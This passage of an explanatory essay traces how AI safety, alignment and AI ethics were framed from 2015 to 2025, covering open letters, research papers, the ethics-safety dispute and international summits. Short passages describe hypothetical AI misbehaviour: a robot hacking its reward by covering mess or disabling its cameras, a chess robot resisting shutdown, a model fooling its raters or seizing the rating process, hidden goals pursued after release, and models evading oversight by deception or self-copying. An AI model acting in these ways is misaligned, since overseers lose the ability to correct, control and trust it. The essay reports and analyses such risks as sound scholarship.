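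Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, spoke in the same session. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as "too alarmist". He said that a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. He credited deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, and noted that the field had not predicted its success. He still saw no consensus on what to do. He thought a ban on lethal drones was achievable but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, so he recommended building safeguards into AI systems.

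The open letter that came out of the meeting was milder still. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. It mentions "potential pitfalls" alongside the possible end of disease and poverty, and recommends research on one requirement, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." In Entman's terms, the letter barely describes a problem, blames nobody, and proposes as a remedy more research by the people invited to sign it.

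Those people signed the letter, which had more than 70 signatories by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The total eventually passed 11,000. Prominent signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. Eight of the 25 members of the sceptical AAAI panel also signed, including both chairs.

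The wording probably explains part of this. In his slides, Selman gives another explanation that probably also mattered, which is that researchers had become more worried because the technology had improved. But a researcher who agreed with the whole 2009 report could have signed the 2015 letter without changing their mind, as they could not have done with a letter about human extinction, because the 2009 panel had also asked for research on unexpected behaviour.

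Because the wording was mild, a signature also showed very little about what the signatory feared, and journalists supplied their own interpretations. One news story, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society as *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control", though the letter contains no such pledge.

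Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was to go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as law and economics.

### Value alignment and accidents

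Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, preferred the term "value alignment". It describes how well a machine's goals match what people want, and it applies to weak machines as well as strong ones. Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while being uncertain what they are, and should learn about them from what people do. The usual practice was to give the machine a fixed goal. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues expressed this proposal as a mathematical game between a person and a robot, then used the same approach to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

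Uncertainty about what its owner wants can give a robot a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would be pleased, worth 10 points to her, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it first announces its plan and leaves her free to switch it off, she will stop it in the bad case, so the loss becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Omohundro's chess robot also used ordinary calculation, but concluded that it should resist being switched off.

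The result depends on the robot remaining unsure what its owner wants. Once it is certain she wants the papers gone, it gains nothing by waiting for her. It also has less reason to defer to her if it thinks she is often mistaken about what she wants. Still, Russell had connected the old fear to a technique that machine-learning researchers already used, inferring a goal from behaviour. The weak point of the name was the word "value", because it invites the question of whose values, which AI ethics researchers soon asked.

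Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, avoided that question. In June 2016 he, Paul Christiano and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about "accidents", by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
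- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers up the mess, or shuts off its own cameras.
- **Oversight.** People cannot check every piece of work, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions.** Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

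"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that nobody needed to bring up extreme scenarios to discuss accidents usefully. Calling the dangers accidents was probably the most successful of the renamings among engineers, because a graduate student could build a simulated room with a vase in it and have results within months. Timelines Wiki calls the paper a landmark, and Burden et al. describe a shift after 2014 from largely theoretical work to experiments. Reward hacking, which the paper illustrates with a cleaning robot, is a small-scale version of Bostrom's paperclip problem. The paper left out the argument connecting the two, so a reader could reasonably think of these accidents as ordinary engineering faults, of the kind that companies fix because customers complain. The word "accident" also leaves out deliberate misuse and suggests that nobody is to blame.

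### Alignment as following instructions

The word "alignment" gained its next meaning from work on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI described a way to make its models follow instructions, which it called aligning them. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the developers then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released later that year, in much the same way.

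The method brought alignment researchers paying customers and millions of users who tested their work every day. It also narrowed the question, because a chatbot that follows instructions well is evidence only that the training works for chatbots, while people can still judge most of the answers. Burden et al. warn that a more capable system trained on approval would do well by being helpful, but might do better by fooling the people who rate it, and best of all by taking over the process that produces the ratings. They call this a problem of *outer alignment*, meaning that the training rewards the wrong thing. *Inner alignment* is the further problem that a system might behave well in training but have acquired some other goal, which it would pursue after release.

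### What researchers publish under the name "safety"

By this time "AI safety" had become a common label for the whole field, and two research teams have tried to measure what it covers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, which brought the total to 2,783 candidates. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the type of risk each addressed.

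The largest of their eight groups concerns "noise and outliers", such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred or some of its training examples carry the wrong label. The smallest concerns "undesirable behavior", and includes Soares's work on corrigibility and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in aviation or medicine, and that treating it as a project about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

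Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows that most peer-reviewed work they count as AI safety has little to do with superintelligence. But the search term "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data, and the two authors acknowledge that they left out the online forums and most of the unreviewed papers where people worried about extinction tend to publish. The size of the smallest group also understates the amount of work on misaligned goals, because the review puts Russell's game and OpenAI's instruction-following paper in a larger group, "lack of control enforcement". The review counts papers, so it can't show whether anyone stayed out of the field because of its reputation.

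Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied the vocabulary of one company. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, together with research publications that the company wrote or co-wrote. A program counted 75 groups of related words year by year and clustered phrases that occur in similar contexts, and the researchers read the passages that mention ethics. These are some of the yearly counts for the website articles:

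| Word group | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The words used alongside "safety" also changed. In 2019 it often appeared in the name Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which researchers tested whether a learning program could avoid hazards. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk, governance and the company's safety and security committee. The meaning of "policy" changed even more clearly. In 2017 it was mostly a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its next action, but by 2024 it mostly meant usage policies and proposals to governments.

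Wilfley and colleagues interpret the near-absence of "ethics" as a sign of ethics-washing, the use of moral language for the sake of reputation. Word counts are weak evidence for this, since a company can write about bias or harm to children without using the word "ethics". The totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so some of the rise in "safety" may only reflect more publishing. But more publishing can't explain why "alignment" fell after 2022. That year OpenAI used "safety" and "alignment" about equally often, and by 2024 it used "safe" and "safety" 17 times as often as "alignment". At some point it also changed the label on a 2023 essay about its plans for advanced AI from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

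### What alignment covers now

The meaning of "alignment" has since broadened again. OpenAI's researchers gave the name "deliberative alignment" to a method of training a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it answers. In one of their examples, which Wilfley and colleagues cite, the model classes a request to forge a document as illegal or unethical. An aligned model in this sense refuses the user because the developer's rules require it, whereas in 2022 the term meant a model that did what the user asked. OpenAI's January 2025 safety report for Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, has a heading that includes the phrase "ethical alignment".

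These uses all fit the broad definition, since in each the system does what somebody intends. They differ over whether that somebody is the user, the company or society at large, and doing what one of them wants can mean going against another. None of these uses requires that people be able to stop the system if its training fails, and that remains the separate problem of control.

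## Why did researchers divide over present harms and future catastrophe?

Bostrom and his readers worked on controlling machines that nobody could yet build, while other researchers measured how ordinary software was already affecting people. Both groups wanted to prevent harm from AI, but by 2023 they were attacking each other in public.

### A field built on measured harms

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s, at about the same time as alignment research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an older tradition of studying how algorithms affect society, which gained momentum when AI systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru is typical of the field's method. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from photographs, using pictures of people with lighter and darker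 skin, and found that the programs erred most often on darker-skinned women. Other researchers could repeat the test, and anyone could see who was worse off and which companies had sold the software.

A warning about superintelligence came with no error rate and no victims, so researchers trained to ask for these had reason to distrust it.

Gebru also had a personal grievance. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a wider complaint in AI ethics that companies which punished people for raising present harms now invest heavily in safety researchers' concerns, or at least claim to take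 them seriously.

The worry about distraction is older than ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might draw attention away from pressing current issues.

### What Gebru, Bender and Torres argue

The disputed paper was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its pause letter of March 2023. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied three days later in a statement published by DAIR (2023).

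They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought it steered attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading and reproducing old forms of oppression, and a few people were gaining power over everyone else.

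Their central argument is that describing a program as a mind shifts responsibility away from the company that built it. The description leads people to believe that somebody is behind the text, so they trust the output too readily and blame the program when it does damage. Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products' output. They also wanted the migrants, artists and gig workers whom AI already affects to have a say, because they did not trust executives or academics with ties to Silicon Valley to decide for these groups. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

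Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, extended the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accused company labs of publishing junk science that misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios. They also denied that language models understand or reason, and compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

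That was a judgement about the models of 2023. Most of their case would hold even if that judgement were wrong, because a wrongful arrest does the same damage whether or not the software can reason. Their dismissal of takeover scenarios would be harder to defend, since it relies heavily on the claim that such systems have no real abilities to fear.

In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, the philosopher Émile Torres attacks the concept of existential risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Existential risk covers both human extinction and the loss of humanity's prospects, and Torres objects to the second part. For many who use the term, Torres argues, those prospects mean a future of "posthumans" and as many as 10^58 digital people living in computer simulations. Someone who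 doesn't want that future has no reason to mourn its loss. Torres adds that pursuing it already hurts people, such as the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour sifting through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's training data.

Torres agrees that extinction in the plain sense would be terrible, but thinks nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. Some reply that a superintelligence could invent methods we cannot foresee, much as a smartphone would look like magic to a Neanderthal. Torres answers that once we allow methods beyond our understanding, we can no longer say anything useful about what the machine would do. Others reply that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Torres compares this argument to a mugger's threat to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless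 you hand over $5. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the tiny chance that he isn't by trillions of victims, you conclude that you should pay him.

The mugger example is a good answer to arguments from tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to people who think the probability is large. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95 percent for annihilation. These numbers may be far too high, and Torres remains "quite skeptical", but the disagreement with Ord and Yudkowsky is then about evidence rather than digital people. Torres also argues there that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, a view on which killing everyone alive would still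 be the worst possible catastrophe.

Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism (which seeks the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) had already accused effective altruists of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

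That history, even if they have it right, doesn't show whether an AI would escape control. Their stronger argument, in an abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do anything, whereas engineers can use standard methods to test a system built for a specific job. This looks like a reason not to build AGI at all, which is also what the most worried safety researchers want.

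### How safety researchers answer

Bristow and colleagues describe each camp's criticisms of the other, but warn that they are describing stereotypes. On their account, safety researchers say the critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. These researchers argue that AI abilities are growing at an unpredictable pace, and that nobody has a method for making a powerful system's goals compatible with everyone else's. If so, they say, working only on today's biased algorithms would do nothing to prevent a disaster.

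Safety researchers also complain that critics call their work a fetish or a religion instead of answering their arguments. They argue that a language model may look like "spicy autocorrect" and still become the core of a system that acts on its own. They consider the TESCREAL charge unfair because it treats distinct ideas as one, and because preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe.

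Bristow and colleagues think the two sides are divided partly because they disagree about how likely out-of-control AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Their views about funding, urgency and law largely follow from these estimates. The two sides also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two researchers who both put the chance of an AI takeover at 1 percent could still disagree about whether to spend the next grant on preventing it or on fixing software that wrongly cuts off disabled people's benefits.

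Some critics accept part of both positions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they think extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance.

### The distraction argument, step by step

The critics' most common charge is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The editors of *Nature* made it in 2023, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Bender was still making it in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews:

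1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype about AI and investment in it. It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
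3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the alarm, without either having caused the other. Executives are influential in AI policy, but also in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually play risks down, so their influence may not depend on warning of extinction. Companies also don't seem to have diverted attention from present harms. Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

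The second premise also has a gap, because attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from a training set might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Risto Uuk and his co-authors show convincingly that critics have not established that warnings about future catastrophe cause people to neglect present harms. They do not show that no distraction occurs, and much of their own evidence consists of single cases, such as Google's image generator. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a reader may want to check how the team chose its cases.

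"Distraction" can also mean at least three things. The public might worry less about present harms, funders and researchers might put their money and careers elsewhere, or legislators might pass different laws. Evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a research recruitment website, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

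Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

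This is how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
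| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the change could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. If the headlines distracted people, the figures in the lower three rows should fall. Only one does, by 0.42 points in Study 2, and its corrected P value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this drop, though it had no British participants and so was not an exact repeat. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

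This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue.

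The experiments can't support that, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas foundations and parliamentary committees have to divide limited money and hearing time. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Even a perfect survey of the public would not show what funders and legislators do.

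Leading with extinction may lose campaigners support, even if it distracts nobody from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They found that concern rose more with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

### Money, careers and laws

On resources, the critics complain that safety researchers have been better organised, recruited students more successfully, and placed sympathetic people in influential positions. Bristow and colleagues note that safety researchers dispute the imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues reply that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but those organisations might otherwise have received more. Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 probably took nothing from research on bias, since he seems unlikely to have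 spent the money there otherwise. The complaint is stronger for careers, because a student who writes a thesis on deceptive AI cannot also write one on hiring software.

Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, so safety research had clearly not driven ethics research out of those conferences. The count is a rough measure because it leaves out unreviewed papers, does not measure salaries or computing power, and includes under "safety" much work unrelated to extinction.

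On legislation, Hanna and Bender say that AI executives who met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023 made voluntary commitments that hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. Swoboda and colleagues answer that Biden's later executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on faked images and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

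Legislators have heard both the extinction warnings and the critics' warning about them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, report that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the 2023 extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Speeches and vetoes are poor evidence for either side. A better test would compare what happened to bills on face recognition or hiring software in many legislatures before and after the 2023 warnings.

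### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller also measured who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the terms in that author's papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If authors in two fields of similar size chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about half.

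The 83 percent figure probably overstates the split. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stay within their own field. These figures combine to give 83.1 percent if the calculation includes no mixed authors, yet 51 percent of the repeat authors are mixed. The calculation seems to either leave these people out or assign each of them to one side, and either choice would hide some of the contact between the fields. However, the "mixed" category is broad, since a researcher with many safety papers qualifies if a single ethics term appears in them.

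Bo and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the distance. They surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as experiments on whether people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Nearly everyone considered such research valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and worked across disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of colleagues' "obsession with a single metric". So part of the division is about what counts as evidence, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe. Most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the fields together, so researchers who avoid such meetings may well be further apart.

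### Attempts to join them

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, as Bo and colleagues summarise them, describe four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety treat each other: open confrontation, ignoring each other, coexisting but working separately, and "critical bridging". They favour spaces for productive exchange between the fields. Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programmes and conferences, starting where the technical problems already overlap. For example, an ethics researcher studying why a program refused someone a loan and a safety researcher studying whether a model is deceiving its overseers both need ways to see inside the system. Both fields also need people who can supervise AI systems reliably.

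Bristow and colleagues first criticize the language of the debate. "Near-term" suggests that discrimination will soon end, and can imply that those who study it are short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters the people who use it, and may be wrong if failures of control arrive within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a man arrested because of a faulty face match was never unsafe. They also argue, from research on political conflict, that people with mixed views help opposing groups understand each other, and that sorting everyone into two camps makes such people harder to find.

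Only a small number of researchers may connect the two fields. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

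## How did governments take up the warnings, and why did they rename the problem?

Before 2023 hardly any government had a policy on losing control of AI. Two public appeals that spring helped put the subject on the agenda of presidents and prime ministers, and 28 countries had signed a declaration about it by November. Fifteen months later the American vice-president told a summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

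### Two appeals in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, and the total later reached 31,810. In its newsletter, the institute also listed Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as signatories.

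The pause letter performs all four of the functions Entman gives to a frame. It defines the problem as AI systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control, and identifies a race between laboratories as the cause. Its moral judgment is that "unelected tech leaders" are wrongly taking decisions that belong to everyone. Its remedy is a public and verifiable pause by all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the companies do not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

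The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind them grew. The signatories replied that "that point is now."

They were vaguer about how a pause would end. They wanted developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody had a test that could meet that standard, and six months was a short time to invent one. They also pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. Few companies stood to lose much from a halt to cloning, but several of the world's largest were investing heavily in language models, and none of the leading laboratories paused.

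The second appeal asked for much less and gained more powerful supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence statement on 30 May. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, but no leaders of Meta. The statement proposes no remedy, but in the press release Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, offered part of one by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for the same level of international effort. He also said that the world had to deal with harms people were already suffering.

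Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the one-sentence extinction statement in full to the European Parliament on 13 September, then set out a programme of her own. She asked members to adopt the AI Act quickly, proposed a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models. The Act can't have come from the statement, because the Commission had proposed it in 2021, and the supercomputer offer would speed up AI development. The statement prescribed so little that she could use its urgency to support almost any policy.

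Bareis and colleagues see the speech as an early sign that talk of catastrophe was turning into policy. They have better evidence from October 2024, when the Commission chose Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave someone who fears loss of control a say in the details. They also suggest that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but that is hard to reconcile with what Vance did as vice-president.

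### Four summits and four names

Britain invited governments to Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken wartime codes, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They used the term "frontier" AI, which describes a model by comparison with others on the market and does not require anyone to imagine a machine cleverer than people. The declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

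The declaration covers the concerns of both sides in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. An early paragraph addresses fairness, bias and privacy in housing, employment and justice. The next separates "intentional misuse" of frontier models from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which brought Wiener's old worry about giving machines the wrong purpose into a diplomatic text. The remedies were not binding. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding and to write policies that "may differ" from country to country, and they placed a particularly strong responsibility on the companies.

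Governments were more precise about control at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects three texts from the meeting. In the most specific, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to people who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported.

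The hosts in Seoul also dropped "safety" from the summit's title, calling it the AI Seoul Summit. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They said they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France, so the French had also dropped the word by May 2024.

| Summit | Stated problem | Remedy | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of frontier models and failures of control, alongside everyday harms | Shared science, safety testing, national policies based on risk | None among those attending; the US and China both joined |
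| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Severe risks from weapons and from models that evade oversight; slow or unequal spread of benefits | Thresholds for severe risk, a network of safety institutes | China, on the ministers' statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access to AI, concentrated markets, energy use | Open and inclusive development, AI in the public interest | The US and Britain |
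| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access to AI's benefits, especially in poorer countries | Shared resources, skills and voluntary cooperation | None by the US or China |

The remedies changed along with the titles, from people who can test whether models evade oversight to computers and training courses for citizens who might otherwise miss out. In Paris the governments did not adopt the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, took the emphasis on access further in New Delhi. Many countries had good reason to welcome this, because they have no frontier laboratories to supervise and might be left with the burdens of a technology that others own.

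### The two refusals in Paris

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told delegates he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His speech can be read as a complete frame in Entman's sense. He warns that regulation might kill an industry just as it takes off. He blames timid officials and foreign governments that burden American companies, with rules such as Europe's on online content and data protection. As a remedy, he proposes a "deregulatory" policy, with the most powerful systems built in the United States on American chips.

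Vance's best argument was that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already at the top. A rule that a large company can afford to follow may well put a start-up out of business. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new things without first proving them safe. This is a serious argument about what governments should do, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable model might escape control. Vance dismissed that concern in a phrase, saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

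The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement. The Law Gazette counted 60 national signatories, including China, and observed that the two countries seemed to have opposite reasons for declining. The United States gave no official explanation, though Vance's speech suggests that it objected to regulation as such. Britain thought the text too weak. Twycross (2025), a British minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security.

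Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was not convinced by this explanation. He said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. Vague statements are usually easy to sign, and Britain had accepted a lot of vague language at Bletchley. It may have refused this time to avoid isolating the United States. But the complaint about security was more than an excuse, because within days the government renamed its own institute to match.

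### What the renamed institutes stopped doing

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament called it the first in the world and gave it the job of testing models and researching their safety. The United States set up its own institute soon afterwards, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency.

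On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

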